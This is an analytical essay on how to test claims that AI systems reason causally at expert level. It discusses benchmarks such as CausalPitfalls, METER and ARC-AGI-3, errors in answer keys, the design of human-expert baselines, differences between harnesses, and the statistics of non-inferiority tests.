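Du and colleagues generated the data from structural causal models, so they know the true effects. Their marking scheme covers more of an expert's work than a yes/no answer could. For estimating an effect, full marks require a defined quantity, the right adjustments, an estimate close to the true value, a statement of uncertainty, a diagnostic check and a discussion of limitations. In another challenge, the data come from a chain of three variables and are consistent with three graphs. An answer gets full marks only if it lists all three, and one that confidently names the true chain gets zero.

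The low scores have several causes besides poor reasoning. Du and colleagues capped every answer at 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which is short for a full analysis. In the version without code, models had to read hundreds of rows of raw data, which no statistician would do unaided. The harder questions also omit instructions to include some things that can earn marks, such as a measure of uncertainty, so an expert who had not seen the marking scheme might lose those marks too.

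GPT-4o marked the answers. To check its marking, three PhD students in statistics independently marked 150 answers, 25 from each of six categories. GPT-4o's marks differed from the students' average by 11 points out of 100 on average. Du and colleagues call this close agreement. It's less impressive because the models averaged about 24%, so a grader that gave every answer zero would have been off by only about 24 points. On counterfactual questions, the average difference was 15 points, more than the models' average score of about 10%.

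An average of absolute differences also does not show their direction. Random marking errors largely cancel over many answers, but a grader's bias towards one style of writing does not. Anyone comparing experts with a system on this test should therefore check the grader on answers written by experts, which the 150 did not include.

A smaller experiment by Du and colleagues shows why a test needs matched cases. They gave three models data on a drink named either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", whose true effect was either beneficial or harmful, making four cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet always called it beneficial, so each model got two of the four cases right. If the test had included only a beneficial HealthPlus and a harmful UltraSugar, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have had perfect scores.

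### Designing a policy study

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sets the most open-ended task of the five. The system receives a description of a policy, its setting and a research aim, and must propose a study, including the method, variables, assumptions and checks. One example is the effect of a tax cut on regional output. A common design compares the change in output in regions that had the cut with the change in regions that did not. If output grew by 8% in the first group and 5% in the second, the estimated effect is 3 percentage points, assuming both groups would have grown at the same rate without the cut.

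The 744 items come from peer-reviewed social science papers. AI agents extracted each paper's design, and four experts with graduate training in economics and public policy reviewed the results. GPT-5.1 scored highest among the models tested on their own, at 0.578 out of 1, and chose the matching statistical model in 49.3% of cases. A harness that divided the work among specialised agents raised models' scores by up to 25.1%.

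A published design is a good answer, but rarely the only one. If only firms below a certain size received the tax cut, a researcher could instead compare firms just above and just below the limit. A grader that checks for the paper's own design would mark this answer down, even if an economist gave it. Nobody can therefore tell how close 0.578 is to an expert's score until experts take the test.

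### Errors in the answer key

A score measures agreement with the answer key, and answer keys contain mistakes. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If all of those errors had made the official answer wrong, a perfect mathematician could have scored no more than 58%. Some were presumably less serious, but the right answers to causal questions about real data are harder to establish than answers in mathematics, which can be checked by proof.

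Random errors make solvers look more alike. On a yes/no test, let a be the share of questions a solver gets right and e the share of wrong entries in the key. If the wrong entries fall at random, the expected score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With e at 10%, an expert who is always right scores 90%, and a system that is right 80% of the time scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 74%. The measured gap is 16 points, although the true gap is 20. Errors in the answer key therefore benefit a developer who wants to show that the system is nearly as good as experts.

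Errors that follow a common misconception do more damage. Suppose that 10 of 100 questions resemble the kidney fragments, where adjusting is a mistake, and the test writer has marked the adjusted answer as correct on all ten. An expert who answers every question correctly scores 90, while a system that always adjusts and is right on the other 90 questions scores 100.

Published conclusions can't settle every dispute either. Du and colleagues gave models data on research grants in the Netherlands and marked them wrong for finding a bias against women. The data come from a 2015 paper, *Gender contributes to personal research funding success in The Netherlands*. Du and colleagues give good statistical reasons for their answer, chiefly that the differences between disciplines look like chance. But a benchmark that took its answer key from published papers, as InterveneBench does for study designs,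 could have marked a finding of bias correct.

Experts who did not write the questions should solve a sample of them before anyone tests a system. Where they disagree with the answer key, the test writers can correct or drop the item. Doing this after the scores are known would let either side remove questions that hurt its case.

### Choosing a benchmark

A benchmark for testing a claim of expert-level causal reasoning should cover the skills named in the claim. Its answer key should not depend on the system under test or on the people who form the expert baseline. It needs room above current scores, because if the system and the experts both get nearly everything right, the results cannot show which is better. Experts must also be able to do the tasks in reasonable time with their usual tools, or there will be no baseline.

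| Benchmark | Expert skills covered | Answer key | Room above known scores | Can experts take it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTUIT | Hardly any | Fixed by the story's authors | Little on the simpler stories | Yes, but expertise is irrelevant |
| CLadder | Identification and estimation, with the graph supplied | Computed; some questions are defective | Unclear for models that can show their working | Yes, with a calculator |
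| Corr2Cause | Deciding what follows from stated correlations | Computed | Little for specialised methods; unclear for current models | Yes, if they know causal graphs |
| CausalPitfalls | Most, except framing a question and designing a study | Simulated; an AI model marks the answers | Plenty: the best score is 43% | Yes, in the version with code |
| InterveneBench | Choosing assumptions and designing a study | Published designs, checked by four experts | Unclear until experts take it | Yes, on a sample of the 744 |

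By these criteria, CausalPitfalls is the best starting point for testing a benchmark claim. A tester would need to lift the cap on answer length, generate new datasets and have people mark a large share of the answers. Testing a domain claim that includes study design also requires tasks like those in InterveneBench, with graders who accept any sound design.

Neither benchmark does much to test whether a system notices a causal problem that nobody has mentioned. The four models Okumura tested, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, showed proper caution in 92% to 100% of trials with academic prompts but in only 7% to 18% of trials with practical ones. After a one-sentence request to reconsider the causal relationships, they showed it in 71% to 100% of the cases where Okumura tried this. The models could evidently recognise the problem, but a system that does so only when reminded is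 of limited use to someone who does not know to ask. A fair test should therefore include questions worded as a manager would word them, with no hint that causation is at issue.

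## The human-expert baseline

Testing a claim that a system matches experts requires scores from experts, and many benchmarks lack them. INTUIT's human scores came from ordinary adults, and InterveneBench has no expert scores to compare with its models' scores. Testers therefore usually have to collect expert scores themselves.

### Who counts as an expert

Four groups might take a test of causal reasoning. Laypeople have everyday causal knowledge but no training in method. Students have learned a method in a course, mostly from clean examples. Trained analysts, such as epidemiologists and econometricians, estimate causal effects professionally, usually with the standard methods of one field. Specialists in causal inference study those methods and know when each one fails.

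Given the kidney stone table, many laypeople would pick treatment B because its overall success rate is higher. A student who remembers Simpson's paradox would adjust for stone size and pick A, but might wrongly do the same with the kidney fragments. A trained analyst should ask when the doctors recorded the size. A specialist should also be able to say what remains possible if nobody recorded it. A urologist knows how surgeons choose treatments, but the specialist may not. A test that scores the choice of assumptions therefore needs people who know both the subject and the method, or it has to let the specialist consult someone who knows the subject.

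Job titles are a poor guide to whether someone is an expert in causal reasoning. A professor of statistics may never have estimated a causal effect, while a junior analyst at a hospital may do so every week. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, points out that "expert" is open to many interpretations and could include people whose expertise has little to do with the question.

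A short qualifying test is a better check. On a test with 20 yes/no questions and a pass mark of 16, someone who answers 90% of such questions correctly will pass about 96% of the time, and someone who answers 60% correctly will pass about 5% of the time. With only ten questions and a pass mark of eight, the weaker candidate's chance of passing rises to 17%, so a very short test passes too many weak candidates.

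The qualifying questions should include matched cases, like the kidney stones and the kidney fragments, and some questions that can't be answered from the evidence given. They should not favour one notation. The tester has to fix the pass mark in advance and report how many candidates failed. The qualifying questions must be different from the benchmark's, because selecting people for their success on certain questions and then reporting their scores on the same questions counts lucky guesses as skill.

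### Recruiting and testing the experts

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its items on human baselines apply just as well to causal reasoning. They concern only what a developer reports, so a developer could get full credit for accurately describing a weak baseline, such as one based on five students.

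For **recruitment and number**, the developer has to state how many people took part and what their qualifications were. To get full credit, the developer also has to explain how it found them and note any likely bias, such as drawing them all from one research group. That bias would matter a great deal in causal inference because people from the same group tend to share a notation, a favourite method and blind spots. McCaslin and colleagues say the developer should ideally calculate beforehand how many people it needs, since a small sample gives a noisy baseline.

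Full credit also requires the developer to say how it motivated the human participants. In an invented example of good reporting, 15 experts with doctorates receive $200 an hour for up to eight hours, plus a bonus that rises with their score. The basic pay would total at most $24,000, a small expense for a company that wants to announce a milestone. But on a causal test, a bonus for correct answers can do harm if it rewards lucky guesses and pays nothing for a justified answer that the data are insufficient. The bonus should follow the same marking scheme as the test.

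The developer must report the time limit and, for full credit, how long people spent on a typical question. In the invented example, they average 7.5 minutes per question. That might be enough for a CLadder calculation, but an analyst working with a new dataset of 500 patients would need much longer. The example also includes an earlier pilot with three experts, whose scores do not count towards the baseline.

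The developer must also list the tools that people could use. The experts in the example have internet access and basic software but no AI assistants. A causal test should allow statistical software and reference books, because analysts use them at work and an agent with a code interpreter has the equivalent. The ban on AI assistants is necessary because experts who secretly consult the system under test would raise their scores towards its own, but the ban is hard to enforce when people work from home.

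The human-baseline items don't explicitly mention dropout or practice with the format, although a general requirement to disclose problems and differences between the two tests arguably covers both. Practice matters because causal terms have technical meanings. An economist may lose marks on "Is this effect identifiable?" only because she doesn't know whether she may assume that all effects are linear. If the system sees worked examples first, the experts should see them too.

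Dropout can raise or lower a baseline. Suppose 40 experts start a long test and the 24 who finish average 78 points. If the 16 who gave up would have averaged 58, the average for the whole group would have been 70. A system that scores 74 then trails the experts who finished but beats the average for all 40. Dropout lowers the baseline if the best specialists are the busiest and leave first. A tester should report how many people started, and compare the early answers of those who left with the early answers of those who stayed.

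STREAM also requires developers who have no human baseline to explain why and offer another comparison. Acceptable reasons include cost, legal obstacles and tasks so easy for people that their scores would be uninformative. These reasons may justify omitting the baseline when a developer is assessing a danger, but not when it claims that its system matches experts, because that claim is a comparison with the missing scores.

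### The students behind METER's scores

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning about short texts, reports human scores. It has 4,145 passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. One passage describes a heart patient with a clot in an artery, which doctors left untreated for four hours while heart muscle died. The first question asks what cut off the blood supply, the second what to expect if doctors reopen the artery, and the third whether less muscle would have died if someone had found the blockage at the first screening.

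| | Finding the cause | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no examples | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with worked examples | 93.3% | 84.7% | 77.5% |

People lead Google's Gemini 3 Pro by about 2 points at the first level and 18 at the third. Giving the model worked examples narrows the gap at the third level to between 13 and 14 points.

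The human participants were five undergraduates with a background in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with text. Li and colleagues describe them in two sentences in an appendix, giving only part of the information STREAM requires.

| STREAM's items | METER's account of its baseline |
|---|---|
| Number and qualifications | Five undergraduates with a background in natural language processing |
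| How the developer found them | Nothing |
| Scores and uncertainty | Averages only |
| Differences from the AI test | A random sample of 100 items, against 4,145 for the models |
| Time and tools | Answers based strictly on the passage; no time limit given |
| Pay and effort | Nothing |

The human scores are all multiples of 0.2 points, as they would be if five people each answered 100 questions at each level. The models' scores come from the full set, so a fair comparison would also include each model's score on the 100 sampled questions at each level.

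Li and colleagues call the scores "human", not "expert", and "expert" would not be justified for these five. The questions don't require expertise in causal inference either. At the first level, the answer is usually in the passage. In one example, a band missed a concert "due to permit issues", and the question is why it missed the concert. The higher levels require more inference, but nobody has to judge whether data support a causal claim.

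Real experts might even do worse than the students. Some of the wrong options contain information that the passage does not support, and a cardiologist who knows what usually happens after an artery reopens could find one convincing. Half of the errors that Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, made on counterfactual questions were of this kind. They count as errors in METER because it tests reasoning from a given text, but they would be less serious in a hospital if the added information were true.

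The way Li and colleagues built METER may also have favoured the students. The language model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers to the intervention and counterfactual questions, and annotators then edited them and voted on which items to keep. The nine annotators were also undergraduates with a background in natural language processing, and the appendix doesn't say whether the five test-takers were among them. Any test-taker who had helped to build the benchmark would have known the four types of wrong option. Even if the two groups were separate, the vote removed items that such students found unclear, without accounting for how models interpreted the passages.

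The 18-point gap could well remain with a better baseline. For now, it is evidence that attentive students outperform these models at reasoning from a text. As with INTUIT, a model's failure on this test counts somewhat against the general claim, but a score of 91% from a newer model would not support it.

### The 90% figure for Humanity's Last Exam

Expert scores can also be reported when no experts were tested. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions in more than a hundred subjects. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), human experts score around 90% in their own domains, compared with 48.4% for the best AI system in February 2026. The article gives no source for the 90% figure.

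In *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's creators, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), list the accuracy of eight models but of no people. The later version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors, also lists eight models and no people. The main text of neither version describes anyone taking the exam. No measurement behind the 90% figure has turned up, so nobody should use it as a baseline.

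Phan and colleagues refer to estimates of how often experts disagree about the questions, but these don't measure how many questions experts can answer. Reviewers might accept 90% of the official answers after reading the worked solutions, yet be unable to find 90% of the answers themselves.

Both versions nevertheless state that the models' low scores show a gap between AI and human experts. The argument seems to be that experts can answer the questions because experts wrote them. Each expert can answer their own questions, but that doesn't show how well another specialist in the same subject would do, especially since the exam's rules favoured questions on highly specific topics.

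The selection of questions adds another bias. Contributors first tried each question on several leading models, and the organisers generally kept only those that the models failed. Suppose that a model and an expert can each answer 70% of 1,000 questions, and that which questions the model can answer is unrelated to which ones the expert can. After the organisers discard the 700 that the model can answer, the expert still scores 70% on the remaining 300, but the model scores zero. The creators acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". The bias is strongest for the models used for filtering and weaker for later ones, such as GPT-5, which scored 25.3%. Anyone who builds a causal benchmark this way should expect the same bias, and could avoid it by choosing questions before trying them on any system.

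### Human answers and correct answers

Even a careful human baseline can't also serve as an answer key. Psychologists have shown this with colliders, causal structures in which two separate causes produce the same effect. In 2017 Bob Rehder and Michael Waldmann published an experiment with 48 undergraduates at New York University. In one story, the students learned that high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. They then rated, on a slider from 0 to 100, how likely one factor was given information about the others.

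A good reasoner should show **explaining away**. When an effect with two possible causes has occurred, finding one cause makes the other less likely, because the first is enough to explain the effect. Suppose there are 400 invented societies, and each cause is present in half of them, independently of the other. Then 100 societies have both causes, 100 have only the first, 100 have only the second, and 100 have neither.

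| | Number of societies | Share with high mobility | Number with high mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 100 | 90% | 90 |
| Urbanisation only | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| Low religion only | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| Neither | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Of the 250 societies with high mobility, 160 are urbanised, or 64%. If we learn that a highly mobile society also has low interest in religion, the probability that it is urbanised falls to 90 / (90 + 70) = 56%. If we learn instead that its people are religious, the probability rises to 70 / (70 + 20) = 78%. The 22-point difference is the amount of explaining away.

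The students' answers differed by only about 10 points. The stories gave no percentages, so there is no single correct figure, but the students' other answers suggest that 10 is too low. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, fitted a causal model to all of each student's answers. Its average settings make each cause 53% likely and the effect about 95%, 71% or 23% likely with two causes, one or none. The calculation above then gives a difference of about 18 points. (This is rough, because averaging the settings of 48 people is not the same as averaging their predictions.)

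The students also departed from the model when they knew nothing about the effect. In a collider the two causes are independent, so learning about religion alone should not have changed their estimate of urbanisation. But they rated one cause as more likely when the other was present.

Dettki and colleagues gave the same problems to four language models. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro moved in the wrong direction. Those two models also violated independence more than the students did. The conditions were not quite equal, because the students had a training phase, an on-screen diagram and a slider that started at 50, which may have drawn their answers towards the middle. The models received a single written prompt and replied with a number.

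Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 newer models with the same 48 students. Most models explained away more strongly than the students and treated the causes as nearly independent. Irrelevant sentences in the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, and asking for step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed under any condition. The students never saw the versions with irrelevant text or meaningless variable names, so it's unclear whether their answers would have been as steady as Gemini's.

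If a test rewarded similarity to people, most of these language models would lose marks for following the causal model more closely than people do. Yet the students' answers may be more sensible than they look, because the fitted models show that people made more allowance than most language models for causes the story had not mentioned. Someone who suspects a hidden common cause of urbanisation and secularism has a reason to treat them as related. Dettki and colleagues concede that the instructions did not rule out such causes, and looking for them is a large part of an epidemiologist's job. A test should therefore state whether unmentioned causes are possible, and mark people and systems against the same answer key.

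These results concern undergraduates. A system that explains away better than the students may not reason better than a specialist, who has learned about colliders as a standard source of bias.

### How far experts disagree

Trained analysts can reach different answers from the same data. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and co-authors gave 29 teams (61 analysts in total) the same records of football players and referees, and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. The teams' estimates ranged from 11% lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players (an odds ratio of 0.89) to nearly three times the odds (2.93), with a median of 31% higher odds (1.31).

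Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction and nine did not. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their colleagues' ratings of the analyses' quality explained the differences in results, so a stricter qualifying test might not have narrowed the range much. The question may have been part of the problem, because it did not specify which differences between players to hold constant.

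In *The Influence of Hidden Researcher Decisions in Applied Microeconomics* (2021), Nick Huntington-Klein and co-authors found similar disagreement on explicitly causal questions. They had seven researchers replicate each of two published causal findings. No two researchers had the same sample size, and for one finding they disagreed about whether the effect was positive or negative. The standard deviation of the estimates was three to four times the average reported standard error. Two of these experts' estimates would therefore typically differ by four to six standard errors, while each 95% interval extends only about two standard errors on either side.

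In a larger study, *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), Huntington-Klein and co-authors had 146 teams estimate how a US immigration programme affected full-time employment. The middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. When the organisers prescribed a research design, this range grew to 4.0 points, largely because teams did not follow the design exactly. The range fell to 2.4 points when teams also received data that the organisers had cleaned. A benchmark that supplies clean data therefore makes experts agree more, partly because they no longer make their own, differing choices about how to clean it.

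One expert's estimate is a poor answer key, because another competent expert might mark it wrong. Accepting any answer within the experts' range is too generous, since on the football question a system could pass with anything from a slight bias in favour of dark-skinned players to a tripling of their odds of a red card. The median odds ratio of 1.31 is more stable, but nobody knows whether it is correct.

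Simulated data, like those in CausalPitfalls, avoid the problem because the tester can measure how far the experts' and the system's estimates are from the true effect. For real data, graders can score the assumptions, the checks and the stated uncertainty instead of the estimate. A good answer to the football question would mention that reasonable choices of control variables lead to different results.

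### Average, best or panel

When experts' scores differ, the tester also has to decide whose score the system must reach. The average expert score is the natural bar for the benchmark claim, which concerns specified people on one test. It also works for the domain claim if the tester calculates a separate average for each kind of task and includes only people who qualify as experts in it. Otherwise, people who design studies well but answer identification problems poorly would lower the bar for identification.

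The best expert's ability is hard to measure because the top score in a group partly reflects luck. Suppose that ten experts each have an 80% chance of getting any question right, and that they answer 50 questions. The top score among them will average about 88%, so a system with the same ability would appear to trail the best expert by about 8 points on average. The tester can correct for this by using half of the questions to choose the best expert and the other half to score that person.

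None of the three readings requires a system to match the best expert, because "expert level" does not mean the level of the best. A critic who insists on that standard has changed the claim. But a developer who claims that a system is better than any human expert has chosen that standard, and should have to compare the system with the strongest specialists available.

A panel's majority vote can be more accurate than most of its members. If five experts are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the vote is right about 94% of the time. But experts with similar training make similar errors. If all five share a misconception that makes them wrong on the same 10% of questions, while each still averages 80% overall, the vote is right only about 89% of the time. The panel's vote is a suitable baseline for a developer who wants a system to replace a committee, such as one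 that advises a drug regulator, but it's too high a bar for a claim that a system matches an individual expert.

The general claim needs a different kind of panel, because nobody is an expert in every field. Imagine an epidemiologist, an economist and an engineer who each score 85 on causal problems from their own field and 40 on problems from the other two. If all three answer every problem, the average expert score is (85 + 40 + 40) / 3 = 55. A system that scores 60 in every field would beat this average, although it is 25 points behind the specialist in each field. The tester should therefore give each problem only to people who qualify as experts in its field, and compare the system with them.

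## Comparing the system with the experts

When qualified experts and a system have both taken a test, the tester must still show that their scores are comparable. A system that had better tools, more attempts or questions that suited it better could outscore the experts without reasoning any better. Even under equal conditions, a small gap may be due to chance.

### Which conditions to match

A tester can give both sides the same information, the same instructions and the same number of attempts. An unequal number of attempts can distort the comparison. Suppose a system answers correctly 70% of the time, and the developer lets it try each question four times and counts the best try. If the attempts are independent, the system scores about 99% (1 − 0.3⁴), while an equally good expert who answers once scores 70%.

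The experts and the system need equivalent tools, but these can't be identical, since an epidemiologist may work through the menus of a statistics package while an agent writes code. Testers also can't equalize speed, memory or cost. A model reads a study protocol in seconds and an expert may need an hour, so a ten-minute limit for both would mostly handicap the expert. An expert also remembers what she tried that morning, while a model has that information only if its harness saves it.

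Matching resources as closely as possible lets the tester attribute a difference in scores to reasoning. However, epidemiologists normally work with software and models are normally used with memory, so scores obtained without these don't reflect how either side performs in practice. For a claim about expert-level performance, it therefore seems better to let each side work as it normally does, provided that both have the same information and number of attempts and neither uses a tool built to solve this particular test. The tester should report time and cost for both sides.

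When language researchers first announced "superhuman" scores, they often hadn't compared systems and people on equal terms. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten English comprehension tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of them. On most tasks, the systems answered the full test, while people answered only 100 of its questions. The people doing one reading task earned $3.60 an hour. The human score was a majority vote on some tasks and an average of individual scores on another. Several entries in the answer keys were wrong or ambiguous. The paper concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance, and also none that people were still better.

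### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, because it was tested with two harnesses that handle memory differently. In each of the benchmark's small games, a player has to work out the rules by making moves and watching what happens. With ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's reasoning and condensed the history when it grew too long.

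In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness of the time discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction (the condensing of old history), the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

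ARC Prize gives every model the same bare interface because this makes models comparable and because a harness can contain the solution. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, reports that a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its builders had worked from three public games, and their strategies evidently suited some games and not others, so a high score with such a harness partly measures the builders' intelligence.

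That objection doesn't apply to a general memory setting. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, made roughly the same distinction when he answered OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He conceded "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought it tolerable if they report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

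The comparison with people is another reason to use the Provider Adapter, since a person playing one of these games remembers why she made her last move. The match is still imperfect, because ARC Prize's human players had no scratch pad, while a model that writes notes to itself in effect has one.

Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers, made little difference with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels, and its scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. With the standard harness, scores at the same six levels ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and Astra did better with no reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). When the setting can change the score this much, a tester comparing the system with experts has to choose it beforehand or publish all the results, because picking the best of six afterwards overstates the system's performance.

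Comparing scores from different harnesses produces a worse error. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW itself had printed, of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, but Astra's did not. On the standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large gain over Sol.

### Counting moves

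ARC-AGI-3 scores a player by how many moves it takes. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the system takes a, the system's score for that level is (h/a)², with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes 20 moves where the baseline is 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. Only moves count, so thinking longer does not lower the score.

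The baseline for each level is the median number of moves made by the people who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes on its launch page, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

Each level's baseline excludes people who gave up on that level, and many did. ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, which means that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, across the 25 public games. All ten players solved the easiest game, while only two of 14 solved one of the hardest. A forum user, momom2, objected that the human score of 100% is true by definition, since ARC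 Prize assigns it to the median successful player. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% under the same rules.

OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the completion rate makes an average of 48% plausible. If that figure is about right, Astra outscored the average tester even with the standard harness. The 48% is for the public games, while Astra's 62.7% is for a private set that is harder for people too. Critics who call 62.7% a failing grade are therefore comparing Astra only with the players who succeeded.

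The people may also have had little reason to persist. They received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each game they solved. They had 20 minutes per game before staff asked them to finish, yet half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Some of these players might have solved the game for a larger bonus. Astra didn't give up early, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 per attempt for a person.

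The people were also new to such games, while developers of recent models have had the public games since 2025 and could train their models on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the possibility of such training for Claude Opus 5, whose gain on a private set of puzzle games was much smaller than its gain on ARC-AGI-3.

The games are relevant to causal reasoning because players discover the rules by intervening. But the rules are deterministic, nothing is confounded, and the human players were members of the public. A causal benchmark could still adopt the method. If an agent has to find out which of several variables affects an outcome, the tester can count the experiments it runs and compare that count with the number specialists need. The tester should also account for specialists who fail, for example by reporting the share who succeed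 alongside the median number of experiments they needed.

### Questions chosen against one side

Humanity's Last Exam generally includes only questions that leading models had failed, which lowers the models' scores relative to people's. A tester who has filtered questions this way can correct much of this bias by keeping the rejected questions too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 causal questions include 700 that an older model answered correctly. The tester discards those and gives the remaining 300 to experts and to a newer system. The experts get 70% and the system 40%, so the experts seem far ahead. But if the newer system can answer 95% of the discarded questions and the experts 70%, the results for the whole pool are different:

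- The system answers 0.95 × 700 + 0.40 × 300 = 785 questions, or 78.5%.
- The experts answer 0.70 × 1,000 = 700 questions, or 70%.

The experts need not answer all 1,000. A random sample of the discarded questions is enough to estimate their score.

ARC Prize also filtered tasks in people's favour, but in a different way. It included a game only if at least two of about ten people solved it completely, and sent the others back to their designers. It deliberately left out games that were easy for a machine but too hard for nearly everyone, because the benchmark is meant to find things that people can do and AI systems can't. Since this selection works against AI systems, a system's success is stronger evidence of how it compares with people than its failure is. A system that fails may still be better than people at other tasks of the same kind.

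A causal benchmark can acquire the same bias by accident. If its developers drop every question on which a trial group of experts disagreed with the answer key, they remove defective questions, but also sound ones that most experts get wrong, such as questions about adjustments that look right but aren't, and the experts' average score rises. An outside specialist should determine why the experts disagreed with the key before anyone drops a question.

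### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

Suppose that experts would get 85% of a large supply of causal questions right and a system would get 75%. A tester gives 50 questions to each side and looks for a statistically significant difference. The measured gap has a standard error (its typical chance variation) of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 50 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 50) ≈ 7.9 points

To be significant at the usual 5% level, the measured gap has to exceed about 1.96 × 7.9 ≈ 15.6 points. The true gap is 10, so the tester will find "no significant difference" about three times in four. Letting developers claim parity on that basis would give them an incentive to run the smallest test possible.

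The same arithmetic undermines some claims that machines have overtaken people. On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task that Tedeschi and colleagues examined, the best system scored 92.4% and people scored 89.0%. But the human score comes from 100 questions, so its 95% interval extends about 6 points either way, well over the system's 3.4-point lead.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claimant. The tester fixes a margin in advance, say 5 points, and starts from the assumption that the system is worse than the experts by at least that much. The system passes only if the data rule this out. In practice the tester takes the measured difference, subtracts 1.645 standard errors, and checks whether the result is above −5 points. (The multiplier 1.645 leaves a 5% chance of passing a system that is exactly 5 points worse.)

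Suppose the experts and the system each give 631 answers, and the experts get 536 right (84.9%) and the system 530 (84.0%). The difference is −1.0 percentage point with a standard error of 2.0, so the lower limit is about −4.3 and the system passes. With 200 answers each and nearly the same scores, 170 against 168, the standard error is 3.6 and the lower limit is about −7. The system then fails because the test is too small to rule out a large gap, although nothing in the data suggests that the system is much worse than the experts.

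The number 631 comes from asking how large a test must be to give a deserving system a good chance. If both sides have a true accuracy of p = 0.85 and the margin is m = 0.05, an 80% chance of passing requires

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m² ≈ 631

answers per side, where 0.842 is the value for 80%.

| Independent answers per side | 95% interval around the difference | Chance that an equally good system passes |
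|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14.0 points | 17% |
| 200 | ±7.0 points | 40% |
| 631 | ±3.9 points | 80% |
| 1,300 | ±2.7 points | 97% |

The last row matters for a domain claim. Suppose a developer has to pass separately on eight kinds of causal task and has an 80% chance of passing each. If the results are independent, the developer will pass all eight only 0.8⁸ ≈ 17% of the time, even when the system is as good as the experts at everything. To have an 80% chance overall, the developer needs about a 97% chance on each kind of task, which takes about 1,300 answers per side for each. Few groups of experts would agree to answer that many questions, which is a good reason to claim fewer skills.

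A pass supports only the claim that the system is at most 5 points worse than the experts. To show that it is at least as good, the tester would have to set the margin at zero, and a system exactly equal to the experts would then pass only 5% of the time. The tester therefore needs some margin and must justify its size. If experts lead students by only 6 points on a benchmark, a 5-point margin could let a system pass that is barely better than a student. Errors in the answer key also widen the margin. If 10% of the entries are wrong at random, a measured gap of 5 points corresponds to a true gap of 6.25 points.

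### Ten experts are not 630 answers

The figure of 631 is valid only if the answers are independent, but answers from the same expert are correlated. An expert who misunderstands colliders, for example, will get many questions wrong for the same reason.

Suppose that ten experts answer 63 questions each and that their scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. The 95% interval for their average extends

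2.26 × 8 / √10 ≈ 5.7 points

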